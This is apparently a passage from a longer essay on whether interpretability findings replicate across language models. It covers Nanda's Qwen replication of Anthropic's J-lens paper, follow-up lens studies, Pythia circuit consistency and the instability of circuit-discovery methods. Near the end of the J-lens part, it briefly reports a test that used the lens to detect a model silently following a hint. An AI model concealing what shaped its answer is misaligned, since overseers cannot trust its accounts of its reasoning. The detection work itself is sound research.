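Anthropic gave outside researchers much more help with a later claim about Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Claude keeps unspoken intermediate results in a kind of working memory. It also introduced a tool for reading those results, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Before publication, Anthropic sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and asked him for a public review.

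Nanda tested the claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B with two researchers he was supervising, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he says they replicated the core claims. However, only two of their six sets of test questions gave a clear success, and three of the experiments he found most convincing on Claude either failed on Qwen or had a simpler explanation there.

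### How the lens works

If a researcher slightly changes one number in a middle layer's activation, the numbers in a late layer change too, both at the same token position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th late number with respect to the j-th middle number. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on a thousand passages of 128 tokens and took the average:

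J = average of ∂h_late(t′) / ∂h_mid(t)

The average covers all the passages, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. On a single passage, the Jacobian partly reflects how the model happens to use an activation in that passage. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across many contexts. Each layer has its own J, which the team computes once and can then apply to any text.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step:

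token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here, norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout consists of the most probable tokens.

The logit lens uses the same formula without J. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one, and this assumption is less accurate in earlier layers. J corrects for this on average. J also includes effects on later positions, so the Jacobian lens can pick up words that the model may say soon but not next. For example, a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may already have recalled basketball, although "basketball" is an unlikely next word. Nanda concludes from Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of several versions of the lens that including later positions explains most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage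 over the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens readout included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes a similar test on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top J-lens token in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

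The lens also gives each token a direction v, which researchers can use to change a model's intermediate result. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each direction the activation contains, a and b, and exchange the two amounts. This adds

(a − b)(v_ant − v_spider)

to the activation. Claude then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions that needed an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

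### Four claims

Nanda divides the paper into four claims:

- Scientific: the model has a "cognitive space" where it stores some intermediate results while working out the next token.
- Methodological: the logit lens and the J-lens can both read this space, and the J-lens does it better.
- Practical: the J-lens is useful for work such as investigating why a model misbehaved.
- Philosophical: the space is analogous to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised systems in the brain.

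He accepts the first two, is partly persuaded by the third and takes no strong position on the fourth. The experiments on Qwen mainly test the first two.

The paper's title refers to language models in general, but all its main results come from Claude. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a less reliable one or none at all, so a complete failure to replicate on Qwen would only have narrowed the claim's scope.

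### What the team did on Qwen

Nanda's team computed J from 25 passages of 128 tokens. Each passage needs one backward pass for each of the 5,120 dimensions in Qwen 3.6 27B's residual stream, so this took 128,000 passes instead of the 5.12 million needed for a thousand passages. Using so few passages is probably harmless, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5.

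The six test sets needed more changes. Each contains prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. Nanda's team wrote new questions to suit Qwen's abilities and changed the measures. Gurnee and colleagues had counted how often the right word was among the top k tokens and how often a swap changed the model's top answer. Nanda's team instead took the harmonic mean of the right word's rank and measured the change in the new answer's probability.

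The last column below applies the four verdicts defined earlier.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen | Nanda's verdict | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal report: swap the item the model has thought of | Weak but positive effect | Replicated | Qualification |
| Layer structure: find blocks of similar layers | Similar blocks, less clean | Replicated | Qualification |
| Directed modulation: hold a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success | Replicated | Qualification |
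| Multilingual: find an English concept behind an answer in another language | Reading and swapping both worked | Replicated | Confirmation |
| Typo: find the correct spelling of a misspelt word | Worked | Replicated | Confirmation |
| Association: find the unnamed theme of a passage | Poor scores | Replicated | Inconclusive |
| Multi-hop recall: find the middle step of a factual question | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better | Simpler explanation, questions too easy | Inconclusive |
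| Poetry: find a planned rhyme | Failed | Failed, perhaps through error or weaker abilities | Inconclusive |
| Arithmetic: find the intermediate values | Failed | Same as for poetry | Inconclusive |

The verbal report result supports the scientific claim more than the methodological one. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that in the early and middle layers, the J-lens ranking of candidate words matched the model's own ranking better than the logit lens ranking did, but the difference was not significant.

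The multilingual test set is the clearest success on Qwen, and the team compared the English word with its Chinese equivalent as a check. But Nanda found the multilingual results on Claude only "mildly interesting" and worried that they could be spurious, because words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar directions. He was more impressed by multi-hop recall, rhyme planning and arithmetic, where Claude computes something new on the way to an answer. None of these three test sets replicated cleanly on Qwen, so his confidence in the scientific claim must come mostly from the Claude results and his prior expectation that such a space exists.

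### A simpler explanation for multi-hop recall

Nanda gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model could identify France and then look up its capital. It could also combine a general sense of Frenchness from champagne with the idea of a capital city, and get Paris without identifying France as a separate step.

In the second case, the directions for countries and capitals might be related like this, where c represents being a capital:

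v_Paris ≈ v_France + c

v_Beijing ≈ v_China + c

Subtracting one line from the other gives v_Beijing − v_Paris ≈ v_China − v_France. A swap pushes the activation along this kind of difference, so swapping France for China would be almost the same intervention as swapping Paris for Beijing. It would change the answer even if the model had never used France as a step.

On Claude, Gurnee and colleagues ruled this out by making each swap at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the two swaps were the same push, they should have worked at the same depth. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better at every depth tested, so the simpler explanation remains possible.

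Nanda blames the questions, and he may be right. A number of legs is less likely to be related to an animal in this way than a capital is to its country. But matching a test set to a weaker model is difficult. The model fails questions that are too hard, which leaves no middle step to find, and it may not need a middle step for questions that are too easy. A good test set needs questions that the model answers correctly and for which the shortcut would fail, and there may be few of these for Qwen.

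### Verdicts before and after the results

The team took its experiments from the paper, but the review gives no criterion for a successful replication of any of them. Nanda says the important question is whether Qwen shows broadly similar phenomena, which leaves most of the judging until after the results are in.

The association test scores a passage by the rank of the intended concept, so a sensible readout can score badly. A typical passage, from a later version of the test, describes a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up their phones. The intended concept is "fame". If the lens ranked "celebrity" first and "fame" fortieth, the passage would score 40, even though the readout was sensible. Nanda looked at examples, saw relevant words ranked well above others, and counted the test as a success.

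His explanation is plausible, but he turned to it only after the scores were poor. Someone could check it by listing the acceptable words for each passage without seeing any readouts, then rescoring both lenses. A longer list would raise the logit lens's scores too, so the J-lens might gain no advantage.

Nanda also judged the multi-hop result after seeing it, but this time he judged against the claim. The effect first looked weak but real, and he stopped counting it as a success when he saw that swapping the answer worked better. He was evidently willing to lower his assessment of a result as well as raise it. Even so, without thresholds for success, readers can't tell how many of the successes a stricter judge would have accepted.

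### When to set a failure aside

Nanda says the poetry and arithmetic failures are plausibly due to "experimenter error or worse model capabilities". These two explanations need separate evidence.

Qwen's weaker abilities can reasonably explain a failure to replicate if Qwen fails the task itself. If it can't complete a couplet with a rhyme, it has no planned rhyme for the lens to detect. The review doesn't include Qwen's success rates on the rhymes or sums, although the team had adapted the test sets to its abilities. If Qwen did both reliably, weaker abilities can't explain the failures to replicate, unless "weaker" means that Qwen reaches the right answers without the intermediate steps. That would be a finding about Qwen and would count towards the verdict.

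It is fair to attribute a failed test to experimenter error if a check points to one. The multilingual and typo tests used the same lens and worked, so a serious mistake in computing J is unlikely. A mistake in the poetry or arithmetic questions is still possible. Nanda reports that a coding agent reproduced the lens fairly well, but that making sure it implements the tests correctly is harder. Errors can also produce false successes, so the tests that worked need the same checks.

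The arithmetic result has a third possible explanation. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, then 42, then 49 appear in the J-lens readout of Claude Opus 4.5. But many models split numbers into single digits, and the J-lens has one direction per token, so a model that writes 21 as two tokens has no J-lens direction for 21, even if it does the sum correctly. The Qwen test could not have worked unless it used only sums with single-digit intermediate values.

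The follow-up study gives this explanation some support. The team asked Qwen for the lowest common multiple of two numbers, which a model can find by dividing their product by their greatest common divisor (GCD). The GCDs ranged from 2 to 10, all single digits except 10. For 27 and 90, the GCD is 9 and the answer is 2,430 / 9 = 270. When the team replaced the representation of 9 with that of 3, Qwen answered 810, which is 2,430 / 3. Qwen can therefore use at least one kind of intermediate number without writing it down.

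However, the team made this swap with concept vectors rather than J-lens directions. The token "gcd" appeared in the J-lens readout, but its J-lens direction had no causal effect. The result supports the scientific claim on Qwen but also shows a limit of the lens. It also makes Qwen's weaker abilities a less convincing explanation for the failed arithmetic test, though the two tasks differ.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for words that span several tokens, which could avoid the problem with numbers. *Template lens* (2026) reports reproducing their main template-lens comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B in a pilot with twelve words. Repeating the arithmetic test with templates for two-digit numbers would show whether tokenization was the problem.

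### What would have counted as failure

Nanda never says in the review what result would have led him to conclude that the core claims had not replicated. He already thought a cognitive space likely and says he didn't need much evidence to be convinced. He also expected some results to differ on a weaker model. Given this, almost any mixture of successes and failures could count as broadly similar to the results on Claude.

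A stricter standard would depend on the claim. For the scientific claim, the essential prediction is that changing an intermediate result changes the answer, and does so at an earlier layer than changing the answer directly. If this prediction failed on a range of tasks that Qwen can do and that have no shortcut, the claim would fail for Qwen. For the methodological claim to hold, the J-lens would have to beat the logit lens on most of the test sets. The Qwen results on the scientific claim are incomplete rather than negative, because the multi-hop questions allowed a shortcut and the other two relevant tests may have been faulty.

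### Help from the original authors

Nanda's team had an advance draft, so it could publish its results alongside the original paper. The draft also included details that outsiders often have to guess, such as which late layer to use, and Nanda says its appendices were very helpful. Anthropic has since released its code and prompts. In its introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses, Anthropic describes Nanda's work as "an independent replication of some of our findings". "Some of our findings" describes what was replicated more accurately than Nanda's own phrase, "the core claims".

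The help also improved the original paper. Its authors supplied follow-up experiments on the France and Paris explanation, and Dehaene and Naccache say the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

The replication is not fully independent. Nanda's team followed the original method closely, so any flaw in it would affect both sets of results. Anthropic chose to invite Nanda, who already expected the main result, and thanks him in the paper for feedback on earlier versions. However, he works for a competitor and reported the failures openly.

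Anthropic could cooperate further by running the Qwen poetry and arithmetic questions on Claude, a positive control that no outsider can provide. If the J-lens found the intermediate steps in Claude, the questions would be sound, and the failures would have to come from Qwen or from how the lens works on it.

### Later tests and criticism

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a public set of lenses for eight open-weight models, including Qwen 3.6 27B, which lets other researchers repeat these tests without computing J themselves. It also includes an R-lens for each model, a modified J-lens that treats some parts of the network as constant when computing derivatives, so that errors build up less from layer to layer.

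*R-lens* compares the R-lens with the J-lens on several models. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens did better overall on every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether the early layers contain no readable concepts or the J-lens can't read them, and the R-lens results show that at least some of the concepts are there.

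The R-lens result also weakens the claim about layer structure. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the J-lens gives four or five bands of similar layers and the R-lens gives two or three, so the number of bands depends partly on the tool. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes a different correction. It treats most position pairs in the average as noise and keeps only the pairs with the largest effects.

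The R-lens study kept only the multi-hop and multilingual questions that each model could answer, which controls for weaker abilities on those two sets. It did not filter its poetry set this way, and it had no arithmetic set. It also removed the intermediate's direction on 30 multi-hop questions, and accuracy fell, usually most with the R-lens. But if the intermediate and the answer have related directions, as France and Paris might, removing one removes part of the other. The check that Qwen failed, swapping the intermediate and the answer at different depths, still needs repeating with better questions.

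Two other replications reached opposite verdicts, partly because they used a measure on which Gurnee and colleagues expected the J-lens to do badly. *J-Lens*, a forum post subtitled as a failed replication on GPT-2, tested how well each lens recovered the model's next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens matched Claude's next-token predictions worse than the logit lens did through most of the network. They considered this a strength, because the lens is meant to show intermediate steps.

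The post's second measure is more relevant because it covers tokens one to five places further ahead, which the J-lens is meant to pick up. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on these too. This is evidence against the J-lens having an advantage over the logit lens in GPT-2, where the logit lens is known to work unusually well. The post did not test unspoken intermediate steps, so its results are inconclusive about the scientific claim.

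*JLence*, a code repository, reports that five of six findings replicated on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its author worked from a blog post about the paper. One of the five is that the code passes its correctness checks, and another is a set of answers about models' desires that the author calls anecdotal. A third is that the J-lens matched the next token more often than the logit lens did in the middle layers of the larger models. This is close to the opposite of what Gurnee and colleagues reported for Claude, but the author counts it as a success because it matches the blog post.

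The repository's controls are more informative than its count. Swapping France for China changed several answers about France, including its capital, language and currency. In Gemma 2 9B, the same swap also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72, so the effect was not specific to France. In Qwen2.5 7B, the swap did not change the answer for Germany's capital.

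The finding that did not replicate is the most important one for the philosophical claim. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped Claude's representation of Spanish for French, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. They concluded that flexible reasoning uses the workspace and automatic processing does not. In the smaller models, the continuation switched to French as well. Removing the main J-lens directions from Gemma 2 9B reduced its multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for random directions. The replication's author suspects that the separation between flexible and automatic processing appears only in larger models, but also used a simpler method than Anthropic's. Qwen 3.6 27B would be a better model for testing the separation, but Nanda's review reports no such test.

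According to AXRLab's *Anthropic’s Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the workspace claim itself unfalsifiable because the paper drops most requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. He also points out that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the data, which they acknowledge. The separation between flexible and automatic processing partly answers his objection, since it could have failed on Claude and did fail on the smaller models.

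The practical claim has had one test with a criterion set in advance. A commenter under Nanda's review used the J-lens on Qwen2.5 7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the commenter had required. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, the J-lens scored 0.591, with a plausible range of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but the range excludes 0.5, which would be chance if the scores use the usual scale for detectors.

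Nanda expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them, and his team's follow-up on Qwen fits that. They noticed that a Chinese token for "what does this mean" appeared when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. When they steered against it, Qwen answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutrition advice instead of recognising the pun. Steering against random tokens had little or no effect. An automated search for more such tokens found only a handful, which the team called disappointing.

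## Attention-head circuits across random seeds and model sizes

In the cases so far, the testers changed the model and usually also the tools and prompts, so a mismatch had many possible causes. With fully open model families, testers can change much less. Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all the models on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, and released 154 snapshots from each model's training. For several of the smaller sizes, it also released nine versions trained from different random seeds, which set the parameters' starting values.

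If a claim about a model's internals doesn't hold when the random seed changes, we shouldn't expect it to carry over from Claude to Llama. In Pythia, the functions of attention heads and the points in training when they form are fairly consistent, but their locations are not. Studies of circuit-search methods also show that two circuits from the same model can differ, which complicates comparisons between models.

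### One sentence, step by step

An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in the attention part of a layer. It moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the current token i, it computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ. For each token j up to and including i, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The attention from i to j is

A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

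where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all tokens m up to i. The weights for each token i add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream. If a head at the last word puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary", most of what it adds there usually comes from "Mary".

A standard test case for attention-head circuits is the indirect-object task. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

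Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked in Pythia for a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) had found in GPT-2 small. It has four kinds of step:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads pick up that "John" has occurred before. (An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and attends to whatever followed it.)
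2. S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, pass on information about the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.
4. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that is already in the text.

Copy-suppression heads, the last kind, had opposite effects in the two families. In GPT-2 small, they lowered the score of "Mary", which hurt performance. In Pythia, they mainly lowered the score of "John", which helped. A head can therefore implement the same rule in two models but affect performance differently, depending on what the rest of the model has already computed.

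### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, then devised measures of how much each step relies on the one before. For the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers, the measure is

share = (effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers) / (effect of ablating all the heads that feed the name movers)

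Both effects are changes in the logit difference. If ablating all the heads lowered it by 2 and ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 1.4, the share would be 70%.

They computed these shares throughout training for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

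Individual heads changed much more. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On another task, the main successor head (which turns "11" into "12", for example) stopped doing this late in training, just as a head six layers later started. The model's performance stayed steady. Anyone who compared two snapshots by listing their heads could have concluded that the model had switched to a new mechanism.

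Larger models generally had larger circuits, and they used duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model did not. These results confirm the later steps of the algorithm across model sizes but only partly confirm the first.

However, the measures test for only one known algorithm, so a share of 50% doesn't rule out a second mechanism working alongside it. The models also have the same architecture and training text, and the tasks are simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may give different results.

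### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Tigges and colleagues counted two circuits as the same if both performed the same steps. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes distinguishing five ways parts of two models can correspond.

| Correspondence | What the models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A part that does the same job | Both have heads that copy the indirect object's name |
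| Position | Where the part is, in absolute or relative terms | These heads are halfway through the layers in both |
| Development | When the part forms during training | They appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Relation | How the part interacts with other parts | In both, an induction head relies on a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configuration | The geometry of the part's parameters or activations | The heads' parameters lie in the same region of the space of possible parameters |

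Trott considers function the only strictly necessary correspondence for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Other correspondences can strengthen the case. A head's position within a layer can be misleading, because the numbering is arbitrary. Heads 2 and 7 in the same layer could swap places without changing the model's output.

Researchers can use the list to say which part of a claim has replicated. Weak universality requires only a match in function, but a claim that Gemma has a counterpart to a particular Claude head at the same relative depth also requires a match in position.

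### Nine seeds, four sizes

Trott tested development and position on heads that attend to the previous token. Such heads are simple and useful for predicting text, so they should appear in almost any language model. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he computed the average attention to the previous token:

Rₕ = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

The experiment measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token. A score of 1 would mean that a head always attends only to that token. The experiment used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of these 36 models was tested on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training, and each test recorded the highest score of any head.

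The highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of all four sizes. A curve based only on the number of steps explained 95% of the variation across all models. Two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 over training, compared with 0.95 for two models of different sizes.

These correlations are high partly because every curve starts flat and then rises. Most of the 16 points were at or before step 1,000 and the later ones were far apart, so the test could have missed differences of several hundred steps. The models also learned from the same text in batches of the same size. Consistent timing within Pythia is therefore weak evidence that a model trained differently would develop these heads after the same number of tokens.

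Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The higher scores may partly result from using each model's highest-scoring head as the measure. The largest of the four models has 384 heads and the smallest has 24, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if typical heads are alike.

Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, Trott found only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also depended on how he defined the heads. They did not hold when he compared each head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one, though the timing results did.

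Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output. *Start Making Sense(s)*, a follow-up by Rivière and Trott (2025), went further by looking for heads that help a model decide which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The study looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it, and compared the model's representations of "lamb" in different sentences with people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

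In the main version of the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. When Rivière and Trott disabled these heads' attention, the model's representations matched the human ratings less well. The match worsened more than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer, so the heads that stood out do have a function in this model.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the search, without the ablations, on all nine seeds of that size. In every seed, attention to the disambiguating word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, so two seeds picked at random have about a one-half chance of having their top heads in different layers.

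This result may not be independent of Trott's. The disambiguating word came immediately before the ambiguous one in these sentences, so a head that attends to the previous token would score well. One of the two layer-3 heads behaved much like this. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". The two studies may therefore have found some of the same heads moving between the same two layers.

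The effect of ablation also differed with model size. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that still attended to the disambiguating word after such changes. But ablating six of them had an effect about 30 times smaller than ablating the chosen heads in the small model, perhaps because other heads performed the same function. A small effect from ablating a few heads in a large model therefore doesn't show that those heads have no function, since others may compensate.

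Training an SAE with a different seed can replace more than half of its latents, even when the model stays the same. In Pythia, changing the seed changes the model itself, but these heads still form at nearly the same point in training.

### When the method causes the mismatch

Tigges and colleagues found their circuits with a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It scores every connection between a model's parts by comparing a prompt with a corrupted version. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted version is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. For each number a that passes along a connection, the score is

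IG score = (a on the original − a on the corrupted prompt) × (average sensitivity of the output to a)

The average covers several blends of the two prompts. The method adds up the scores for each connection, averages them over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuit changes when the model stays the same. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks. In one test they bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 new datasets from them with repeats allowed. In others they generated new prompts or paraphrased the existing ones. Overlap again means the connections found in both circuits as a share of those found in at least one.

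| What changed | Average overlap | Shared connections if each circuit had 100 | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.561 | 72 | 44% |
| Freshly generated prompts | 0.790 | 88 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 | 15% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the prompts for one of the tasks, subject-verb agreement, were not paraphrased. But the first row gives a useful baseline. If someone found a way to match the parts of Gemma and Llama circuits and measured an overlap of 0.56, the circuits would differ no more than two runs on one model do on average.

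Other choices had larger effects. Changing the version of the method, how it combined scores, or what it put in place of the removed connections sometimes produced almost entirely different circuits. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts with random noise, and the circuit depended on how much noise they added.

Some of this instability may be specific to very small circuits. For the chat version of Llama, the circuits in the comparison of settings had between 3 and 33 connections, so one or two changes could greatly alter the overlap. On the indirect-object task, their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs, and there is little reason to expect such poor approximations to match each other.

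Tigges and colleagues' comparisons of whole circuits probably include some of this noise too, since they used the same method with only 70 prompts for the indirect-object task. Their evidence that individual heads changed roles is less affected, because it came from separate tests of each head's behaviour.

A better scoring method can remove part of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies a connection's total change by its average sensitivity, even if the change and the sensitivity occur at different stages of the blend. Suppose there are two stages. In the first, the output has a sensitivity of 10 to a number that does not change. In the second, the number rises by 1 but the sensitivity is zero. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (10 + 0)/2 = 5, although the number had no effect on the output at any stage.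 Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change and sensitivity within each stage before adding them up:

CEAP score = (0 × 10) + (1 × 0) = 0

The method was tested on GPT-2 and Pythia models with several samples of 1,000 prompts each. The circuits it found from different samples overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's circuits did, and often more.

But CEAP did not remove the differences between circuits found for different wordings of a task. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model itself uses different circuits for different wordings.

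The verb task is the only one Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase, so their overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. They also averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide such groups, whereas Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. Makou and colleagues' work on rare and common words showed that low overlap alone doesn't establish that the computations differ. In one example from Wu and colleagues, though, the difference did affect behaviour. A circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when they applied it to another sentence.

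Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of removing each connection in GPT-2 small, rather than approximating it with EAP-IG. A connection's effect still typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Using more prompts would give a better estimate of the average but would not reduce this variation. A tester who compares two models therefore needs to use the same mix of wordings for both.

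### Several correct circuits in one model

In Méloux and colleagues' study, two settings produced different circuits in the chat version of Llama for the same task, which was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. One circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28. Their overlap of 0.086 works out to three shared connections. Yet each circuit agreed with the full model on about 80% of inputs, so agreement with the model gives no reason to call one right and the other wrong.

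Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so noise can't be ruled out there, but an exhaustive check is possible in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed all the network's circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also found 25 different logic-gate explanations that fitted the activations exactly.

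They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two give the same output for every input but compute different intermediate values. For A = 1 and B = 1, the first computes "A or B" as true, then outputs false because both inputs are 1. In the second, both intermediate values are false.

Researchers tested whether the network used a given algorithm by changing the neurons that were supposed to hold an intermediate value and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tested passed perfectly. Together, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways, each using different neurons or a different reading of their activations.

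Swapping Texas for California in the Dallas example is the same kind of test, and passing such a test in the small network did not rule out a rival explanation. A tester who makes the swap in Gemma should therefore also test any rival explanation they can think of, as Nanda's team did with countries and capitals on Qwen.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data can't determine a single value for it. Two teams could study identical copies of a non-identifiable network, do everything correctly and report different circuits. But a language model has to handle far more inputs than the four possible for XOR, and those could rule out many rival explanations. According to a 2026 paper by Méloux and colleagues, the instability of EAP-IG is consistent with non-identifiability but could also come from having too few prompts or from the method's approximations.

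### Comparing models without choosing an explanation

If each model has many valid explanations, comparing one from each is a poor way to decide whether the models work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose testing whether two models share an interpretation, meaning an algorithm that explains how each does the task, without having to specify that algorithm. They call sharing an interpretation "interpretive equivalence".

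One definition treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, where an implementation is a network that could carry out the algorithm. One implementation of the indirect-object algorithm might have its name movers in layer 4 and another in layer 9. The definition considers all possible implementations, so it doesn't tie the algorithm to a single arrangement of heads.

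Nobody can list every implementation for a language model, so Sun and Toneva developed an algorithm that estimates equivalence and tested it on transformers. They also derived necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence based on how similar the models' representations are. Their mathematical guarantees link these representations to the models' circuits and to the algorithms that explain them.

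Unlike most replications, such a test checks whether two models share an interpretation without checking what that interpretation is. Suppose it found that Claude and Gemma share an interpretation of the Dallas task. If Claude identifies Texas first, Gemma should too. But the result would be the same if both models went directly from Dallas to Austin, so it could not confirm the claim about Texas. If the models were not equivalent, at least one would have to work differently from what the original claim describes, but the test would not show which.

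Two models can have similar representations without sharing an algorithm, as Hollowell's test with token embeddings suggested. Comparing their representations therefore requires a control for similarity that comes from the input text, such as two models known to solve the same task in different ways.

Only Anthropic, or someone working with it, could run the comparison on Claude and an open-weight model. If the two turned out to be equivalent, outsiders would have a reason to treat their results on the open model as evidence about Claude, at least for that task.

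## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested on Gemma, Llama and GPT-2

The Pythia circuits consist of whole attention heads, which every transformer has. The circuits Lindsey and colleagues reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku consist of latents from a trained dictionary, and each describes a single prompt. Repeating this work on another model requires a dictionary for that model, and several groups have trained dictionaries for small open-weight models. The Dallas result has replicated well. The finding that Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line has replicated in only a few models. Different methods give different accounts of how models compare and add numbers.

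### How an attribution graph is built

The method replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A per-layer transcoder replaces a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs but are harder to train. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents.

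To build an attribution graph, researchers run a prompt through the model and keep its attention patterns fixed. At each layer and token, they add an error node containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the substitute model gives the same output as the real one on that prompt. The attention patterns and errors would differ on another prompt, so the graph applies only to the prompt used to build it.

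With attention and normalisation held fixed, the input to each latent t is a plain sum:

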